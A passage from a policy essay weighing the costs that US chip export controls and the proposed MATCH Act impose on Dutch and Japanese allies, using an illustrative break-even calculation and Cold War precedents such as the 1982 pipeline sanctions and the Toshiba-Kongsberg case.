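Nobody seems to have stated the forecast that allies would join the controls as precisely as the other forecasts. In 2022 Sullivan described many American efforts abroad as "in lockstep" with allies, but he was talking about the past. The administration then implied the forecast by restricting American toolmakers before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to anything, counting on them to follow.

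The Dutch and Japanese did follow within a year, and they kept the right to decide case by case. Buchanan said the more aggressive option would have been to apply the foreign direct product rule to all chipmaking equipment bound for China, without negotiating with them. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that equipment exports to China doubled after the controls began. Buchanan said he would have preferred to do "even more, even faster".

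The financial forecast has held so far. ASML is having a record year, though the AI boom makes the loss of Chinese customers easier to absorb. The forecast that allies would be willing to cooperate has held only in part. The MATCH Act's deadline for allies suggests that its sponsors think voluntary cooperation has not gone far enough. If the act becomes law, the Dutch and Japanese governments will have to decide in 2027 whether to refuse sales that they have so far chosen to allow.

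## How much alliance strain should count if the forecasts are wrong

Under the MATCH Act, Dutch and Japanese companies could start losing sales in 2027 because of forecasts that may take until 2040 to check. If the forecasts prove wrong, the policy was not necessarily a mistake, since a sensible precaution can turn out to be unnecessary. But the precaution still has to justify its cost, much of which falls on allies even though the United States sets the policy.

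### Whose losses count

An official who counts only American losses will see almost no cost in banning immersion lithography machines, because no American company makes them. Nearly any chance that the ban helps would then justify it. If allied losses count equally, the ban needs a stronger justification, because a full ban might cost ASML about €5 billion a year in sales.

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger describe how a dominant power can gain by forcing a foreign company to do something that is worth more to the power than it costs the company. The company's loss then matters to the power mainly because it makes the company resist. They add that pressing the company's government instead gives up some of this gain, but may bring in companies that the power cannot easily reach. The foreign direct product rule, which threatens ASML, roughly fits the first approach, and the MATCH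 Act, which first gives the Dutch government a deadline, roughly fits the second.

The United States has self-interested reasons to care about its allies' losses. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) studied 77,000 international agreements signed between 1800 and 2020 and found that trade between two countries tends to grow after they sign treaties. In their theory, when the world fragments, a declining dominant power loses along with its allies. Their data cover treaties of every kind, so the findings are only suggestive evidence that a quarrel over chipmaking equipment could harm the United States later.

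A better reason to count allies' losses is consistency. Amodei argued that the controls would mean only the United States and its allies had the most powerful AI, and Jake Sullivan defended the diffusion rule in similar terms. Anyone who credits the controls with making allies safer should also take those losses into account.

### Three ways the forecasts could be wrong

If powerful AI arrives around 2040, allied companies would bear the controls for about fourteen years, and each year would probably cost them more than the last. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) compares today's controls with those of CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949. American officials promised a short list of controlled goods but kept lengthening it, because civilian technology has military uses, every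 crisis brings calls to punish the rival, and politicians gain by accusing an administration of leaving gaps. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno about a daily fight against other agencies that wanted to control more.

The controls would also become less effective each year. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that such controls work best in the short term, before the target adapts. If a Chinese company were selling a good immersion machine by 2034, the orders that ASML gave up in 2027 would have held China back mainly in years when powerful AI did not exist, and much of the cost to allies would have been wasted. But the EUV control could still be worth keeping in a long contest, because it costs ASML little during the present shortage and EUV machines are the hardest to copy.

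The military reasons for controls would still apply in the meantime. According to reports that Lind and Mastanduno cite, China's military has used restricted chips for modelling related to nuclear weapons and stealth technology. But China's Academy of Engineering Physics, which the United States had blacklisted, used Intel and Nvidia chips that anyone could buy on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. A ban on lithography machines does not stop those purchases. The military case is therefore stronger for controlling and tracking finished chips than for banning machines that make ordinary ones.

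Powerful AI could also come too soon for new equipment controls to matter. Under the House version of the MATCH Act, allies would have until late August 2027 to match the American rules. A Chinese factory that lost a delivery that autumn would have needed months to install the machine and more months to make chips with it, so China's supply of AI chips might not shrink before 2028. If a decisive AI system appeared in 2027, the lost sales would have come too late to affect who built it. Limits on finished chips work faster, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

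Earlier allied losses look more worthwhile in this case. The Netherlands has granted no EUV licences for China since 2019, which already limits how many AI chips SMIC can make. The new losses might still be worth bearing if the contest went on for years, because chips stay useful after powerful AI arrives. Every copy of an AI system needs computing power to run. The new losses would be a complete waste only if whoever built powerful AI first immediately gained a permanent advantage.

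The worst outcome for allies would be controls that fail to slow China at all. Lind and Mastanduno, like other critics, think scarcity may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a game-theoretic model with a similar result, in which very strict controls push the rival to innovate and very lenient ones let it evade them. If the controls are speeding up Chinese innovation, allied companies will have lost sales and helped a competitor.

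The record up to December 2026 does not support this fear for lithography and AI chips. Lind and Mastanduno wrote in 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success had made the controls look weaker than they do now. Their warning fits etching tools better, because Chinese suppliers are taking a growing share of that market.

The Cold War evidence is also mixed. The Pentagon estimated that despite the embargo, Soviet smuggling and spying cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union stayed behind mostly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it stole, and Chinese companies are much better at this.

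Governments can limit the waste if they notice that a control has failed and end it. The MATCH Act would make that difficult, especially the Senate version, which has no expiry date.

### A break-even calculation

All the numbers in this calculation are invented. They show how the parts fit together and are not estimates.

expected benefit = chance that the forecast is right × effect of the control × what is at stake

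Suppose that falling behind China in powerful AI would cost the United States and its allies €3,000 billion, shared equally, and that the control would prevent a tenth of that loss. If the forecast were certain to be right, the control would be worth €300 billion. Each year, allied companies lose €5 billion and Chinese retaliation costs the allies another €1 billion. Weaker cooperation later, for example when an ally turns down the next American request, costs the United States the equivalent of €2 billion for each year the control lasts. Over three years the cost is

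3 × (€5 billion + €1 billion + €2 billion) = €24 billion

and the control breaks even if the chance that the forecast is right is

24 ÷ 300 = 8%

The break-even chance depends on whose gains and losses go into the sum.

| Whose gains and losses count | Value if the forecast is right | Cost per year | Break-even chance, 3 years | Break-even chance, 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | €150 billion | €2 billion | 4% | 20% |
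| The allies alone | €150 billion | €6 billion | 12% | 60% |
| All of them together | €300 billion | €8 billion | 8% | 40% |

Suppose that everyone agrees on a 10 percent chance over three years. The United States expects to gain €9 billion after costs, while the allies expect to lose €3 billion. They can therefore disagree about the control in good faith even though they share a forecast. Together they expect to gain €6 billion, so both sides would expect to be better off if the United States paid the allies between €3 billion and €9 billion.

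The result depends more on the stake than on any other number in the calculation. At a stake of €30,000 billion, the break-even chance for the whole alliance over three years falls to 0.8 percent, and at €300 billion it rises to 80 percent. People will accept almost any quarrel with the Dutch if they expect AI to decide the balance of world power, but very little conflict if they expect it to be a useful but ordinary technology. No one can measure the stake, so the calculation cannot resolve this disagreement.

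Lengthening the period from three years to fifteen raises the break-even chance from 8 to 40 percent. This is a little unfair to the control, because powerful AI is also more likely to arrive within fifteen years than within three. If the chance is 8 percent in every three-year period, the chance over fifteen years is

1 − 0.92^5 ≈ 34%

which is not far short of 40 percent. The gap disappears if the allies stop paying once the technology has arrived. Time alone therefore does not make the control a bad bargain.

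The bigger problem is that the control becomes less effective over time. If Chinese toolmakers catch up enough that the control prevents, on average, only a twentieth of the loss over the fifteen years, it is worth at most €150 billion, and the break-even chance is 80 percent. That chance would be even higher if the allies' yearly losses grew, as Lind and Mastanduno expect.

### When pressure weakens the control

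Coercing allies adds to the cost of the control because angry allies cooperate less, and it can also change how well the control works. Suppose a deadline for allies raises the cost of weaker cooperation from €2 billion to €4 billion a year. The total yearly cost then rises by a quarter, to €10 billion, so the control must be a quarter more effective to be as worthwhile as before. If the pressure instead makes the control a quarter less effective, the break-even chance over three years rises from 8 percent to about 13 percent.

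One way this happens is that foreign companies design American parts out of their products. Lind and Mastanduno give the example of satellites, where American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005 while American export rules gave foreign makers a reason to avoid American parts. Other factors may also have contributed to the fall.

Allies can also refuse to add new products to their control lists. Bown argues in *The Return of Export Controls* (2023) that allies will be less willing to agree to a control the more severe the penalty for breaking it. A government negotiating under threat may also delay, and CEPA warns that delay gives China longer to stockpile.

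Pressure has nonetheless strengthened the chip controls so far, since it probably brought the Dutch ones forward. Any damage to the controls is likely to come later, when companies have had time to redesign their products and governments face a new request. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) finds that a dominant power can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries are then more willing to depend on it. The BIS exemption for 33 countries is a weak promise of this kind, because BIS can withdraw it.

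### The gas pipeline dispute of 1982

How heavily to count weaker cooperation depends on how long allies stay angry. Two Cold War disputes give some evidence. The larger one began with a plan to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe.

European governments wanted to depend less on oil from the Middle East and, because unemployment was high, they also wanted the construction work from the pipeline, which was to run about 5,000 kilometres. According to *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (Dziggel, 2016), John Brown Engineering in Britain was to supply 21 turbines and Nuovo Pignone in Italy 57, while French and West German companies had orders for compressors, rotors and steel pipe. John Brown and Nuovo Pignone used technology licensed from the American company General Electric.

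The Reagan administration feared that gas revenue would pay for Soviet weapons and that Moscow could threaten to cut off the supply. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, the administration banned American technology from the pipeline project. In June 1982 it extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies with American licences, as the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982) explains. The extended rules also covered existing contracts, so John Brown could break American law by delivering a turbine it had built in Britain and sold before the rules existed.

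European governments told their companies to deliver. France issued its order on 22 July and said it could not accept the unilateral measures (Past Daily's *France Defiant Over Proposed Pipeline*). Britain directed John Brown not to comply with the embargo, and the company shipped the equipment it had in stock. Nuovo Pignone broke the embargo too. The Commerce Department cut off American exports to offending French companies, but Reagan soon softened the penalties to avoid a serious breach, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban*.

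Margaret Thatcher, who was close to Reagan, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister thought the policy might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. Europeans also resented that Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain, which let American farmers sell to the Soviet Union while European engineers could not. An article on the website Riddle argues that America's unwillingness to share the cost damaged its credibility and doomed the sanctions. The Dutch could make a similar complaint today about American sales of AI chips to China.

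The Heritage Foundation's *Resisting Pipeline Pressures*, published that July, defended the American position. It argued that the European companies had signed earlier contracts with American firms that restricted transfers of the technology, and that companies that broke those contracts should be prosecuted. This argument answers the complaint about broken contracts better than the complaint about sovereignty.

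Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. Dziggel finds that conditions in Poland had barely improved and that the sanctions had made virtually no difference to Europe's decision to build the pipeline. The day before he lifted them, Reagan (1982), in *Reagan letter to Thatcher*, told her that he expected joint policies on energy, high technology and credit within months, and predicted that these would affect Soviet behaviour more than the unilateral American measure had. A president who is backing down has reason to say this, but Thatcher welcomed the decision and backed a common approach to economic relations with the East (Hansard's *Soviet pipeline sanctions*).

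Cooperation recovered quickly. In 1983 Western governments agreed to limit the Soviet share of West European gas consumption to 30 percent, and by 1987 the share was about 25 percent. Hirsch (1987), in *Export Control Policy*, reports that some people credited the sanctions with persuading Europe to accept this limit. The United States also began deploying nuclear missiles in Europe in 1983, a much more important request of its allies. Romanow and Inboden (2022), in *The Lessons of Reagan's Pipeline Crisis for Competing with China*, argue that Secretary of State George Shultz persuaded Reagan to drop the sanctions because he wanted to keep the allies' support for the missiles.

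The political quarrel was therefore mostly over within a year, but only after the United States gave way. No one knows how long it would have lasted otherwise.

The commercial effects lasted longer. According to Hirsch, General Electric won back its European business, but its Italian and West German licensees looked for other suppliers or began developing their own equipment. The American heavy machinery maker Caterpillar saw its share of the Soviet market fall from 85 percent in 1978 to about 15 percent in 1984, with most of the difference going to its Japanese competitor Komatsu. The pipeline sanctions explain only part of that fall, because the period starts well before they were imposed.

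### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines, which helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had refused Soviet buyers until it learned that French companies were selling them similar equipment. This suggests that an ally's restraint can weaken quickly when other allies don't share it.

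The United States first raised the sale with Japan in 1986. According to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account by an analyst who worked on the case, Japan denied the allegations for about a year and admitted a violation only after the American press and Congress took up the story. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Bown cites an estimate that the United States would need to spend $8 billion on new ways to track the submarines. A Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000.

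The Reagan administration was more restrained than Congress. It opposed mandatory penalties and compensation claims, arguing that the real problem was the allies' export control systems (American Presidency Project). By September 1987, Japan had increased its criminal penalties and tightened its licensing, and Norway was about to introduce a new law (Reagan Library, 1987). In January 1988, the CoCom countries agreed to enforce their controls more strictly and to shorten the list of controlled goods, according to Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. They hoped this would persuade Congress not to punish the two companies. Congress still passed sanctions that August, but it had softened them, partly because the US military bought Kongsberg's missiles.

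Both allies cooperated more closely after the scandal than before it. But the 1988 law also let the United States ban imports from companies that later broke CoCom's rules and sue them for damages. Bown thinks these penalties might have made allies less willing to control new products, but the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, before that could be tested.

The two disputes ended differently partly because Japan and Norway had accepted the rule that their companies broke, while the European companies of 1982 had broken no rule that their governments accepted. A National Academies study describes the same distinction in West Germany, which agreed that militarily critical technology needed controls but disputed using them as a foreign policy sanction. The MATCH Act's purpose is closer to CoCom's, but like the pipeline sanctions, it would penalise business that allies' own laws allow, in this case Dutch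 and Japanese sales and repairs.

### How allies have behaved since 2019

In the chip disputes, no allied government has yet told its companies to defy the United States, as France and Britain did in 1982. Most protests have ended in compliance, and Japan's 2024 protest ended in an exemption.

One reason for the difference is that the United States now has more leverage. John Brown had finished equipment in stock, whereas ASML needs a continuing supply of American light sources. This dependence also weakens the EU's Blocking Statute.

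Compliance is therefore poor evidence that allies agree. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had accepted limits only "under significant duress". Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, gives more credit to patient diplomacy, technical consultations and goodwill from working together on sanctions against Russia. She adds that the Netherlands and Japan never matched every American control; neither, for example, has barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese factories.

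Poland's reaction to the diffusion rule shows how much an ally's angry words can differ from its conduct. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) quotes the founder of a Polish AI company, who thought Poland's place in the second tier might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War. President Andrzej Duda said the rule would harm the country. The article still forecast that Poland would keep buying American weapons and hosting American troops. Less than two months later, Washington announced it would withdraw the rule, so this dispute, like the one in 1982, cannot show what happens when the United States refuses to yield.

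Allies have meanwhile started to hedge, as in the reported Korean trials of Chinese etching tools. Another example involves AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

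Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run AI on computers they control, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, in reserve. Chinese companies now lead in releasing such models, so American restrictions may push allies towards Chinese technology. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states can train frontier models at the pace of the leading companies, because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the necessary computing power.

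Even modest hedging by allies could reduce American influence. Clayton and colleagues estimate that a dominant power's influence grows disproportionately as it approaches control of the entire supply of an input. A first alternative supplier, even a small one, can therefore reduce that influence much more than its market share would suggest. A mediocre Chinese etching machine might make a Korean chipmaker less afraid of losing American ones. In lithography, allies have no such alternative to the American parts in ASML's machines, so they will probably remain easier to pressure.

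### How much weight to give the strain

People who would give alliance strain little weight can point to the Cold War. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits export controls with a critical role in the Western victory. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, judge that CoCom worked despite decades of smuggling and complaints. But neither paper argues that Washington can disregard allied anger. Marks stresses that the United States led a coalition, and Galeev and Sastry attribute CoCom's success to cooperation.

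That further step is the author's own inference from the evidence. Allies have protested in almost every dispute since 1982, but they have usually gone on cooperating, and the alliances have survived. The military reasons for controls would remain even if powerful AI were decades away. So weaker cooperation should count for little in the sum.

This argument relies too much on the Cold War. The Soviet army stood on West Germany's border, and trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of the CoCom countries' total. China poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands and is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* adds that American leverage rested partly on allies' trust in US security guarantees, and says those alliances are now fraying. The American retreat in 1982 also did much to preserve the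 alliances.

Lind and Mastanduno give the strain much more weight. They want Washington to keep the controls narrow and avoid applying its rules to allied companies, because each quarrel makes the coalition harder to hold together. Romanow and Inboden argue that the United States should save its pressure for the request that matters most. Bown argues that Dutch and Japanese leaders have to convince their voters that the controls serve their countries' security. American officials accept part of this reasoning. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* reports that one told Reuters after the October 2022 rules that unilateral controls would lose effect over time if other countries did not join.

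The same concern could apply to a future agreement to limit dangerous AI, although this extension is again the author's own argument. Governments would need to know where the most powerful chips are and who uses them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that registers of chips and monitoring of supply chains are feasible because so few places make advanced chips. An agreement would therefore need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, which have borne much of the pressure over chips. If they came to see every request about chips as an attempt to help American companies, they might refuse one that was in everyone's interest.

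Allies may cooperate despite recent strain. In 1983, European governments accepted American nuclear missiles within about a year of a bitter quarrel with Washington, presumably because they thought they needed them. A Dutch government that believed an AI agreement would make its people safer would probably sign it, however much the controls had hurt ASML. Past strain is likely to matter only when a government is undecided or has to take Washington's word for a threat it cannot check. Governments may often have to take Washington's word about AI, since most of the leading laboratories and much of the relevant intelligence are American.

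### What the United States might owe

The controls may have been reasonable when the United States adopted them even if they turn out to have been unnecessary, just as someone who insures a house that never burns down has not made a mistake. But if a neighbour was pressured into paying part of the premium, the neighbour has a claim whether or not the house burns down. In the same way, the United States may owe something to the companies and governments that paid for the controls, whether or not the forecasts were right.

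No one seems to have defended this position in print in the debate over chips, so the argument for it is the author's own, though parts of it have support. Romanow and Inboden advise Washington not to impose more pain on allies than it would bear itself, and to give them an alternative when it does impose costs. The 1988 law let the United States claim damages from foreign companies that broke agreed controls. A debt to allies would reverse this, with the United States owing companies that obeyed controls they had not wanted.

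An American official could reply that the allies also benefit. If the controls prevent a Chinese military advantage, Dutch and Japanese citizens are safer too, and both governments had their own reasons for restricting some machines. This reduces what the United States owes the allies but does not cancel it. In the invented example, the allies' security is worth €15 billion to them at a 10 percent chance, but it costs them €18 billion. The United States would owe them for the sales they gave up only because of American pressure, not for controls they would have chosen anyway.

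Compensating ASML in cash would be hard to defend in a year when it is making record sales. Its small suppliers have a better claim, and so do companies that lose business to Chinese retaliation. Allies might also exaggerate their losses, or delay controls they already wanted so that they could be paid for them.

Help in kind would avoid some of these problems. Bown expected American, Japanese and European subsidies for new chip factories to replace some of the equipment makers' lost sales. In 1982 the United States offered some European companies other contracts, though it had nothing suitable for John Brown. The later agreement to rely less on Soviet gas worked better because it came with the development of Norwegian supplies. Romanow and Inboden give another example. In 1985 Saudi Arabia increased its oil production, partly at American urging, and the lower price cut Soviet revenue and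 saved European importers money.

For chipmaking machines, the United States could promise not to interrupt ASML's supply of American parts, help small suppliers find new customers, and let the Dutch and Japanese help decide when a control is no longer useful. Sharing that decision would cost American taxpayers very little, and it would protect allies from the outcome that would hurt them most, a control that stays in place for years after China has learned to do without their machines.
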